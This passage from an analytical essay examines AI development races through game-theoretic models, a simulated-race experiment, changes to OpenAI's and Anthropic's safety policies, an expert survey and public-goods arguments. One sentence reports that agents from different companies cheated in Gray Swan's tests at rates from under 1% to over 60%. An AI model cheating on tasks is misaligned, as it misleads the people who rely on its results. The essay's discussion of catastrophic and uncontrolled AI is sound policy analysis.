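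If the danger above the safe level is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing forever is not a stable outcome, but keeping pace with safety research is. At intermediate levels of danger, both outcomes are stable. Two firms that expect each other to race will race, while two that expect restraint can keep to the safe pace out of self-interest, since if one sped up, the other would too. No court or government is needed to enforce this.

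Safety research advances at a fraction *g* of the fastest speed at which a firm can develop AI. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability rises. If the danger is constant above the safe level, restraint is possible when the rate of disaster is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), and racing forever is ruled out when that rate exceeds (1 − *g*)α.

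Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and the rate of disaster is 0.45. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. If it moves at 80% of that speed, the thresholds fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing forever is no longer stable. Faster safety research encourages cooperation because a firm that keeps to the safe pace gives up less. This is the opposite of what risk compensation would suggest.

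The middle case may also answer Grace's question about why coordination is so hard. The people racing could all prefer the slow outcome and still race, because each expects the others to race. To stop, they need to change those expectations, which is easier than getting people to act against their interests.

But the model makes restraint look easier than it would be in practice. It has only two firms, both know exactly how much capability is safe, and each can see what the other is doing. In reality, nobody knows the safe level. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, though a government can hide a data centre more easily than a company can hide a product.

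A pact can also hold without inspectors if each side gets something it values. *The IAEA Solution*, a model named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When winning is very valuable, whether this works depends on how far ahead the leader is.

### What rivals should know about each other

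In the basic model, the team with the best score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If one of two states has a performance lead of *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)),

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 77% of the time if *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/*e*, as in the basic model.

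More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety improves a state's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also affects whether information makes the race more dangerous. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, letting both states see each other's capabilities increases the danger only if decisiveness, *m*, is above about 6. At lower values it makes the race safer, because states that discover a large gap in capability compete less, and this outweighs the harm from states that discover a small one. The basic model's warning about information therefore depends on a small lead being nearly certain to win.

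Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. In 1961, it learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to its own 40. A mistaken belief about a rival made that race worse, but the danger came from the number of missiles, not from skipping safety work to finish first. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose their historical cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

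Much of what AI companies can't see about their rivals is internal progress, since the best models may be months from release. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that see each other's progress only after a delay. A firm that breaks a mutual slowdown can then build a lead before its rival responds. When the danger is high enough to make restraint possible but not to guarantee it, the slowdown holds only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could help by tracking companies' unreleased models.

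This is nearly the opposite of the basic model's conclusion. Teams in the basic model make one choice and can't react to each other, so they can use information only to judge how tempting it is to cut corners. Firms that can react also use it to catch a rival that breaks its word. Information is therefore most useful when rivals already have some arrangement to protect, and most dangerous when they have none and are close in the race.

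The loser's precautions may matter too, since either state could cause the disaster if both test the technology. Suppose both states' precautions matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability. The formula in Emery-Xu and colleagues then implies that each state chooses 45% less safety than if only the winner's precautions counted, unless it would have been completely safe anyway. Each chooses less because part of the benefit of its precautions is to protect a rival's victory, which it hardly values.

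### When rules help and when they don't

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when a government should force developers to be careful. In their model, teams copy whichever strategy is most successful. Careless teams work faster, but each risks a setback that wipes out its gains.

In a short race for a large prize, two teams of the same kind share the prize, but a careless team beats a careful one and takes all of it. A team that races once against each kind of rival therefore collects one and a half prizes if it is careless and half a prize if it is careful. Careless teams also finish sooner. If they work *v* times as fast, carelessness spreads unless the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), but the teams as a group would be better off careful whenever that chance is above 1 − 1/*v*.

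For *v* = 1.5, this gives three cases.

| Chance of a setback | What teams do | What is best for the teams as a group | Would a safety rule help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cut corners | Cutting corners | No, it would slow useful work |
| 33% to 78% | Cut corners | Being careful | Yes |
| Above 78% | Take care | Being careful | No, they are careful already |

In a long race, careful teams do better because income along the way matters more than the final prize. They can also start carefully and then copy whatever the rival did last, which gives the rival a reason to be careful too. Copying works badly in a short race, which may end before anyone can respond.

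The table makes sense for a setback such as a failed product, but not for a catastrophe. Han and colleagues define the best outcome by what the racing teams get. Their results also hold when racers share the damage from a setback, but the model leaves out harm to the public. Getting superintelligence 1.5 times as fast would not justify a 30% chance of killing everybody. If the model counted harm to people outside the race, rules would start to help at a much lower level of risk.

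### Testing the assumptions

Most of these models assume that finishing first is very valuable. In Gan's model, halving the effect of a head start on a company's odds of winning lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. A real AI race might not have such a decisive winner, but developers' beliefs about this affect how they behave even if they are wrong.

The models also assume that safety slows developers down. In an online discussion of the basic model, *AI arms race*, a commenter objects that teams need some kinds of safety for their AI to be effective at all. This is true, as the customers who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 show, but it helps less than it seems to.

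Suppose the first 0.1 of safety puts a team at no disadvantage in the race, because customers insist on it. In the two-team example with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety stays at 0.4, because both teams have as much incentive as before to cut corners on the rest. If the first 0.3 carries no disadvantage, the leader's safety rises to 0.5, because it can use its 0.2 lead to add another 0.2. (Neither case is in the original paper, but both follow from its reasoning.) Commercial incentives can set a minimum level of safety without stopping teams from competing by cutting safety above that level.

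A less obvious problem is that many of the models treat progress in safety research as given. Fudenberg and Koh fix its speed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race between the United States and China, assumes that both countries learn about safety at the same rate, and proposes an extension in which each chooses how much to invest. Until more models include that choice, they will be of little help in judging whether competition also takes resources from the research that the technical approach relies on.

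The remaining assumption, that developers don't fear their own disasters enough, isn't necessary in the basic model. Its teams dread a disaster and still accept a 60% chance of one. Stafford and colleagues get similar results even when a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

Developers' estimates of the chance of disaster matter more. Suppose a government values winning at 1, losing to a careful rival at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. If it thinks racing has a 30% chance of ending in disaster, winning the race is worth 0.7, so it has a reason to try. If it thinks the chance is 60%, even certain victory is worth only 0.4, and it would do better to let the careful rival win. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a recent online essay, lets readers enter their own estimate of the chance of doom. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but this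 is no longer true of the AI race when the estimate is high enough.

Two firms that would hold back if they knew how dangerous AI was might race if they thought it was half as dangerous. Evidence of the danger could therefore slow a race, even if it didn't help anyone make AI safer, as long as the firms believed it.

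## How people and companies behave under competition

The race models predict that developers with close rivals will cut corners on safety. This is hard to test because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and nobody can rerun the past few years with fewer of them. Researchers can instead run simulated races with ordinary people, read what companies write when they change their safety policies, and ask experts.

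### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and paired them to play rival technology companies. The analysis covers 338 of them, since most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Participants were in their late twenties on average, and 44% came from South Africa.

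In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points that round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, but if their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

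The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. In the 90% version, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45% chance of losing everything. The loser kept their points, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

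Players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds would win by half a step instead of tying. Even in the 90% version, this carried only a 10% chance of a setback and raised expected earnings from 59 points to about 99. But in the more dangerous versions, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect to do far worse than two who always chose Safe.

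| Maximum chance of a setback | How often people chose Unsafe | Expected points each if both always chose Safe | Expected points each if both always chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that people's attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would influence how often they chose it. Neither prediction came true. They added the 10% version later, and people chose Unsafe more often there, but that group also included many more South Africans. After they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer statistically clear.

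This makes it slightly less likely that evidence of danger will slow a race. These players knew the exact odds, and raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not visibly change their behavior.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

The rival's last move did seem to matter. In one analysis, a player with a 45% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival played Safe would have had about a 66% chance after the rival played Unsafe. In the analysis that the researchers had planned in advance, the link was less than half as strong, at least for players who had just chosen Safe, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. That analysis allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, which may hide part of the players' influence on each other.

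The evidence is weaker on falling behind, the subject of the paper's title. The effect of a player's position depended on what had happened in the previous round. The table, calculated from the researchers' most detailed analysis, shows how being one step further ahead changes a player's chance of choosing Unsafe if that chance would otherwise be 50%.

| Previous round | Chance of choosing Unsafe if one step further ahead |
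|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 43% |
| Only the rival chose Unsafe | 48% |
| Only the player chose Unsafe | 54% |
| Both chose Unsafe | 55% |

Being ahead made players noticeably more careful, and being behind made them less careful, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis ignores players' first-round choices. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

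Fernández Domingos and Han also found both patterns by exploring the data after their planned tests had failed. The copying would probably show up again, because it fits earlier experiments on repeated games, but the effect of falling behind might not.

### What the game leaves out

The experiment's largest gap is that it had no group that played alone, so it can't show how much of the carelessness came from competition. The unsafe option paid more in every round whatever the other player did, so some people would presumably have chosen it even without a rival.

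The setback also hurt only the careless winner, who lost a few pounds, whereas a disaster with a powerful AI could kill everyone, including the loser. This might make real developers more careful than the players were, because they would fear their rivals' accidents as well as their own. It might also make them less careful, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

Companies differ from the players in other ways. They have boards, lawyers and regulators, and one bad release can lose them customers for years. They don't know the odds of a setback, and they usually can't see how carefully a rival has tested its models. A company that wants to match its rivals therefore has to guess how careful they are, and it may underestimate their care. States have even more people to consult and even less information about each other.

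The experiment weakens one objection to the race models, that only unusually reckless or hostile people would behave as the models predict. The participants were strangers with no grudge against each other, and their willingness to gamble did not predict their behavior.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, covers AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to change its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

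OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches four conditions to the adjustment. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI doesn't specify the comparison, but presumably it means more protective than the rival's safeguards.

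The third condition is easier to meet than it sounds. If a rival already sells a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon, a second such model adds little danger, because a terrorist can use the first. Every later company can make the same argument, so one careless release could weaken safeguards across the industry. The fourth condition limits this only a little, since a company could meet it by being slightly safer than its most careless competitor.

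The argument is also much weaker for misalignment than for misuse. A second misaligned system is a new source of danger, whatever the first one does. OpenAI's policy covers both kinds of harm, but the clause doesn't distinguish between them.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. It is fair to criticise the clause, but permission to lower safeguards is not evidence that OpenAI has lowered any. The law may also limit how far the company can lower them. OpenAI has since published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit with new requirements in California and the European Union.

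In its charter, by contrast, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project whose values it shares, and to help it, if that project comes close to building human-level AI first. The two statements are consistent because one is about careful rivals and the other is about careless ones. In both, OpenAI's conduct depends on what its competitors do, much like that of the players who copied each other.

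### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. But the first version allowed for loosening these restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. From October 2024, the policy also included a footnote that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

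In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Semafor reported that one executive told *Time* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so the company often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety. And one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND says nobody can currently achieve the level of security meant to stop the world's most capable hackers. Reaching that level would probably require help from national security agencies.

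Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix lists promises that depend on competitors. The strictest promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
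|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed those measures, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
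| A careless competitor is close behind | No specific promise to delay, although Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row is the situation the race models describe, and the one in which a promise would be most useful to everyone else. Under the first row, Anthropic will, in effect, use its lead time for safety and stop when the lead runs out.

Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is plausible if the company that pauses is much more careful than the ones that overtake it, but every company tends to believe this about itself. In Gan's model of three equally careful companies, the chance of catastrophe fell when one company slowed down alone, though by much less than it would under a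 common rule.

Anthropic also writes in the policy that the situation in which one developer pauses while careless ones press on "has not yet arisen". So the company gave up its promise because of competition it expected, before that competition had forced it to choose. This is weak support for the view that careful developers will keep unilateral promises under pressure. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, as it was before it made the promise.

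### Has testing become shorter?

Competition may reduce safety by leading companies to spend less time testing models before release, but the public evidence is thin. The Decoder wrote in 2025 that OpenAI had reportedly shortened its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4. OpenAI says it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built automated tests to keep up, which it uses alongside slower expert reviews.

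A shorter test of a model is not necessarily worse, because a computer can ask it a million questions overnight. But automated tests mostly find the kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of, so a company that replaced a month of expert work with a night of automated testing would probably miss more unfamiliar failures.

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, a change that competition may have had nothing to do with. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality work. It also discloses that the previous round had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Testing less often gives the staff more time for each round, but it also allows a model to change more between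 rounds.

The clearest problem is with tests that nobody can speed up. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to test whether its models help people do dangerous biological work. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. If a hypothetical trial took nine months and a new model came out every three, each result would describe a model three generations old. Releasing models more slowly would fix this, but hiring more staff would not.

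### Safeguards that survived

There is also good evidence that companies keep some safeguards under pressure. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of protection, which includes filters against biological and chemical weapons. It says it did this alone and at reasonable cost. It also put strict biology filters on Claude Fable 5, despite the risk of losing customers.

Rivals have also copied each other's precautions. Within a few months of Anthropic's first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later added filters like Anthropic's. Governments then borrowed from these policies. California, New York and the European Union now require or expect frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". It is the strongest evidence that one careful company can improve the others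 without a treaty, but Anthropic hoped for this result and is also the main source for it. GovAI agrees that the companies' policies helped shape the laws.

Competitors sometimes cooperate directly. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misalignment in a pilot exercise. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites this as an example of cooperation between companies and argues that fear of antitrust law may deter them from doing more. If so, governments could remove this obstacle to cooperation even if the companies remain just as determined to win.

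In these cases, companies mainly gave up money, computing power and some customers. Anthropic restricted Fable 5 instead of delaying it, and its promise to copy a competitor's better safeguards requires no delay. This fits the view that time is what a developer in a race is least willing to give up.

### Would a monopolist have done the same?

A company rarely changes a policy for only one reason, and it has motives to misreport its reasons. Its public statements could therefore exaggerate or hide the effect of competition. Blaming rivals sounds better than admitting that a safeguard was expensive, but a company that has cut its testing to beat a competitor is unlikely to announce it.

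Competition is a good explanation for why Anthropic stopped promising to pause, but a poor one for why it rewrote its thresholds. A company without rivals would have just as much trouble as Anthropic telling whether a model has crossed a threshold and keeping out the best hackers in the world. But if it couldn't meet its own security standard, it could wait until it did.

Other changes are harder to classify. In May 2025, the same month it activated the third level of protection, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It said the threats in question did not depend on a few employees stealing a model. That may be right, but the earlier standard might also have delayed a release. Outsiders can't tell which consideration led to the change, and people inside the company may not be sure either.

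Competition also can't explain the differences between companies that face the same competitors. In Gray Swan's tests, their agents cheated at rates ranging from under 1% to over 60%, even though the companies sell to much the same customers. Managers evidently have a good deal of freedom to decide how careful to be.

The timing of changes to companies' safeguards would be better evidence. If competition is the cause, we would expect a company to loosen its safeguards soon after a rival catches up and tighten them when its lead grows. It will be years before anyone can test this properly, because there are so few companies and so many other things happen in the same months. A public record of how long each model spent in testing would help, and companies could easily provide one.

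### What 272 experts think

Experts may know things that companies don't publish. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The panel had 272 people from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which were held between September and November 2025.

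The panel considered 24 risks, and each expert rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming the world carries on as it is, and once assuming companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

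Sixty-eight experts claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, meaning a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to gain an advantage. They rated its severity at an average of 3.49 out of 5, level with the two other highest-rated risks. They put the chance of a catastrophe from it at 16.6% if nothing changes and about 7% with pragmatic efforts, a cut of roughly 60%. The estimated chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities fell by only about 44%, from 21.5% to 12%.

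That difference is the most interesting result for the argument about cooperation, because it suggests that the experts regard racing as a serious but fairly manageable problem. They thought the risk could be cut by more than half without a world treaty. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so one expert may have been thinking of company standards and another of an agreement between the United States and China.

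The 16.6% includes outcomes far less severe than extinction, such as a financial loss of $100 billion. It may also be too high, because people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks are probably more worried than average, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good forecasters do. When all 272 experts named the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers.

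The study cannot settle whether racing is harder to control between companies or between states, because its definition combined the two. In the written comments, one expert thought that the industry could ease the race with "a little bit of coordination", perhaps through an insurance company that developers jointly own and use to police each other, but was less certain about the international level. Another believed that only governments and similar bodies could defuse the race efficiently, particularly between countries. A third pointed out that commercial competition and geopolitical tension might worsen each other. Saeri and colleagues expect the international problem to be harder, since most laws apply only within one country.

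The expert panel adds less independent evidence than its size suggests. Its members have read the same race models and company policies as everyone else, and The Anh Han, who helped to run the laboratory race, is one of the study's many authors. The experts can, however, compare risks. No experiment or company document could show whether racing deserves more attention than, say, cyberattacks, so informed opinion is the best evidence available on that question.

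### Pressure from home and from abroad

The second premise of the technical case was that developers will use safe methods without anyone forcing them. Their behaviour supports this for safeguards that cost some money or lose them a few customers. It supports it much less for safeguards that require a developer to stop while others continue, because Anthropic was the company most willing to promise to stop and has withdrawn that promise.

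Much of the pressure on a leading American company comes from other American companies, which are usually its closest competitors and which their own government can regulate all at once. Suppose the leader is two months ahead of its nearest domestic rival and seven months ahead of its nearest Chinese one, and the safe method takes ten months. In the basic race model, with an enmity of 0.5 between the American companies, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.4. If a national law made its domestic rivals equally careful, the leader would be racing only the Chinese company, and its safety level would rise to about 0.78 even with a much higher enmity of 0.9. With these invented figures, the law would reduce the chance of disaster from 60% to 22%.

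Foreign rivals limit what such a law can achieve. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if the company has strong evidence about all of them, and evidence about a Chinese developer is much harder to get than evidence about OpenAI. A foreign state is also more likely than a domestic competitor to try to steal a model. Under Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, developers would not need to treat each other as threats to their models if a credible safety regime bound them all. An agreement that included China could therefore make one of the most expensive safeguards cheaper.

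Foreign competition can also weaken the domestic law before it is passed. Anthropic blames slow progress in Washington partly on a new emphasis on competitiveness, and one expert on the panel observed that racing leads developers to lobby harder for deregulation. A politician who fears losing to China has a reason to leave American companies alone, even when those companies are mainly trying to beat each other.

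## Whether one careful leader is enough

The third premise of the technical case is that one or a few careful developers will be enough, whatever the others do. That depends on what kind of benefit safety is. Some benefits reach everyone once one person provides them, while others are lost if anyone fails to do their part.

### Asteroids and smallpox

A public good is something, such as clean air, that nobody can be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everybody contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, also described best-shot goods, for which only the largest contribution counts, and weakest-link goods, for which only the smallest does.

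Suppose three people contribute 2, 5 and 9 units. The sum is 16, but a best-shot good would have a level of 9 and a weakest-link good a level of 2. If the first person gives 4 instead of 2, the weakest-link good doubles to 4 and the best-shot good stays at 9.

The economist Scott Barrett applied these ideas to problems between states in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a Resources commentary on climate negotiations, gives the two standard examples. In the first, an asteroid will hit the Earth in 25 years and probably wipe out humanity. One country would gain enough from deflecting it to justify covering the full cost, so it wouldn't need other countries to cooperate.

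The second example is the eradication of smallpox, which killed more than a million people a year when the campaign began. Nearly all of them lived in poor countries, but rich countries gained too, because they could stop giving an expensive and sometimes dangerous vaccine. Every country had to take part. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977, and the disease might have survived if health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated the people nearby. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and according to the commentary, the same campaign would be unlikely to succeed today.

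A review of Barrett's book concludes that without coordination, the world will tend to undersupply best-shot goods. These goods look easier to supply, but each country that could pay would prefer another to do so. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer found the same pattern among people who decided one after another how much to contribute. Players left contributing to others most often when only the largest contribution counted, and least often when only the smallest did.

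### Finding a safe method and using it

Discovering how to build safe AI is a best-shot good. If one team finds a reliable method and publishes it, nobody else has to find it, and other teams' failures don't matter. A focused effort could solve this part of the problem without any agreement between rivals.

But a safe method protects people only from the systems that developers build with it, whereas deflecting an asteroid protects everyone, even if only one country does it. Smallpox is a better comparison. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, but the disease lasted another 181 years. The vaccine was a best-shot good, but eradication was a weakest-link good because it required every country to stop the disease from spreading.

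Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, make a similar distinction. They treat breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification as best-shot goods, and basic safety measures and monitoring as weakest-link goods, because unsafe development anywhere could put everyone at risk. They consider it wasteful to negotiate a treaty over a safety measure that an organisation can adopt alone, or to concentrate on single companies when a measure works only if states coordinate.

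Only developers able to build dangerous systems need to be careful, so the use of safe methods is not a pure weakest-link good. Monaco's caution doesn't matter, for example, because Monaco can't build a superintelligence. At present there are few capable developers, nearly all in two countries, which makes the problem much easier than eradicating smallpox. Their number will probably grow, though, since better algorithms let people do more with ordinary hardware. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as people can. Most presumably had no chance of success, but some of the people running them dismissed safety concerns.

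Having more developers also creates more chances for an honest mistake. Suppose a system is unsafe, and each developer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to build. With four developers, there is a 34% chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten, the chance is 65%. Even without malice or greed, the most optimistic developer decides for everybody, a problem known as the "unilateralist's curse".

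### Four developers

Suppose four developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that harms everyone. The chance that all four avoid one is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18.5%.

| What changes | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.5% |
| One developer becomes perfectly safe | 14.3% |
| All four halve their risk | 9.6% |
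| One becomes perfectly safe and prevents half of the catastrophes the others would cause | 7.3% |
| One becomes perfectly safe and two others adopt its method | 5.0% |

Eliminating the risk at one company achieves less than half as much as a moderate improvement at all four. The difference is greater when one developer is careless. If three developers have a 1% risk each and the fourth has a 20% risk, the total risk is 22.4%. Eliminating the risk at the three careful developers lowers the total only to 20%, but bringing the careless one up to their standard lowers it to 3.9%.

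The risks at different developers are probably not independent. Frontier developers hire from the same small group of people and train their models in similar ways, so they may share the same mistakes, and a disaster at one would be evidence that the others are at risk too. In the extreme case, all four use one method that works for all of them or for none. The total risk is then 5%, and a single team that finds the flaw and tells the others can remove all of it. Safety is therefore closer to a best-shot good the more alike developers are.

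The example also assumes that each developer's risk stays the same whatever the others do, whereas in the race models it depends on what the others do. And it assumes that the safe developer does nothing to protect anyone from the other three.

### A leader that protects everyone

Supporters of the third premise reject that last assumption. They argue that a leader who is far enough ahead can build safe AI before anyone else builds dangerous AI, then use it for defence. Its AI could repair software before a rogue system breaks into it, design treatments for engineered diseases, and help find secret projects. To match the benefit of halving everyone's risk in the four-developer example, a perfectly safe leader would have to prevent only about a third of the catastrophes its rivals would otherwise cause.

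Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a version of this in 2024. Under his plan, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and restrict its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its lead to gain military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it, until its adversaries were so isolated that they were better off accepting the offer than competing. *The Hopium Wars* (2024), an essay by the physicist Max Tegmark, quotes the proposal at length and attacks it.

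This plan requires the export controls to work and the coalition to stay together. The coalition also has to develop AI quickly without neglecting safety, and the adversaries have to give in peacefully once they fall behind. Amodei may no longer favour all of it, since he has more recently argued for slowing down.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out a different version in June 2024. He wanted the United States to compete hard so that it could "cash in" part of its lead (quoted in Rendall and colleagues) and do extra alignment work at the most dangerous time, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems would build better AI systems faster and faster. The United States would then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

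His plan gives safety a more direct role than Amodei's does, but it also requires more restraint. Somebody has to recognise the dangerous moment, and the US government has to be willing to slow down just when speed seems most valuable. The government also has to slow every American developer, since the leader's closest rivals are usually domestic.

Both plans depend on geopolitical cooperation eventually. Amodei's ends with the adversaries accepting a bargain, and Aschenbrenner's ends with an international regime. They disagree with supporters of an early treaty about timing, because both would win first and then reach an agreement on the winner's terms.

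### How large is the American lead?

Finke and Scher et al. estimate the lead at six or seven months, although the best released models differed in quality by only 2.7% in March 2026.

None of these directly measures the lead that matters. Both sides may have better models that they haven't released, and a company that releases its models late looks further behind than it is. A gap in test scores is also a poor guide to how long catching up would take, because a gap of 2.7% might take a month to close on one test and a year on another.

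The American advantage in hardware is far larger, at about seven to one, so American developers could in principle give half their computing power to safety research and still have 3.6 times China's total for everything else. This would be a better use of the lead than waiting, at least for research that more computing can speed up. But the hardware advantage has produced a lead of only half a year, so it evidently doesn't turn into lead time very efficiently.

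Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give several reasons why leads tend to be short. Catching up is easier than being first, partly because a follower can train its model on answers from the leader's. A follower can also steal the leader's model. The two authors rate AI companies' security at 2 or 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 would keep out the most capable states, and think reaching 4 or 5 would take much longer than a few months. That assessment is more than a year old, and AI may since have helped defenders, attackers or both.

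US policy has not consistently protected the lead either. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on powerful chips, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 to China under certain conditions. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's plan, whether or not it was good policy for other reasons.

### The same months can't be spent twice

A leader needs its lead both to make its AI safe and to make it powerful enough to protect the world from its rivals' systems, and these goals compete with each other.

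Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest imagining AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If each level takes a month, a state with a seven-month lead is seven levels ahead. If AI speeds up research so that each level takes two weeks, the same lead puts it about 15 levels ahead. So a short lead could become decisive during an intelligence explosion, which is the best argument for taking these plans seriously.

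If the leader stops for five months to work on safety while its rival continues as before, its lead shrinks to two months, or about four levels. The leader then has a safer AI but may no longer be able to protect anyone with it. If it doesn't stop, it keeps its 15-level lead but may not control its powerful AI.

One careful leader might still be enough if it needs only a few weeks of extra safety work, or if it can use a strong AI for defence without dominating anybody. Better computer security, for instance, doesn't depend on a rival being 15 levels behind. But stopping a nuclear-armed state from building its own superintelligence probably requires either dominance or that state's consent.

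### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark argues that winning the race to AGI would be worthless. He calls it a suicide race, in which both sides lose as soon as either one finishes, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He thinks this because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. An American sprint to AGI would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and both sides would then neglect safety.

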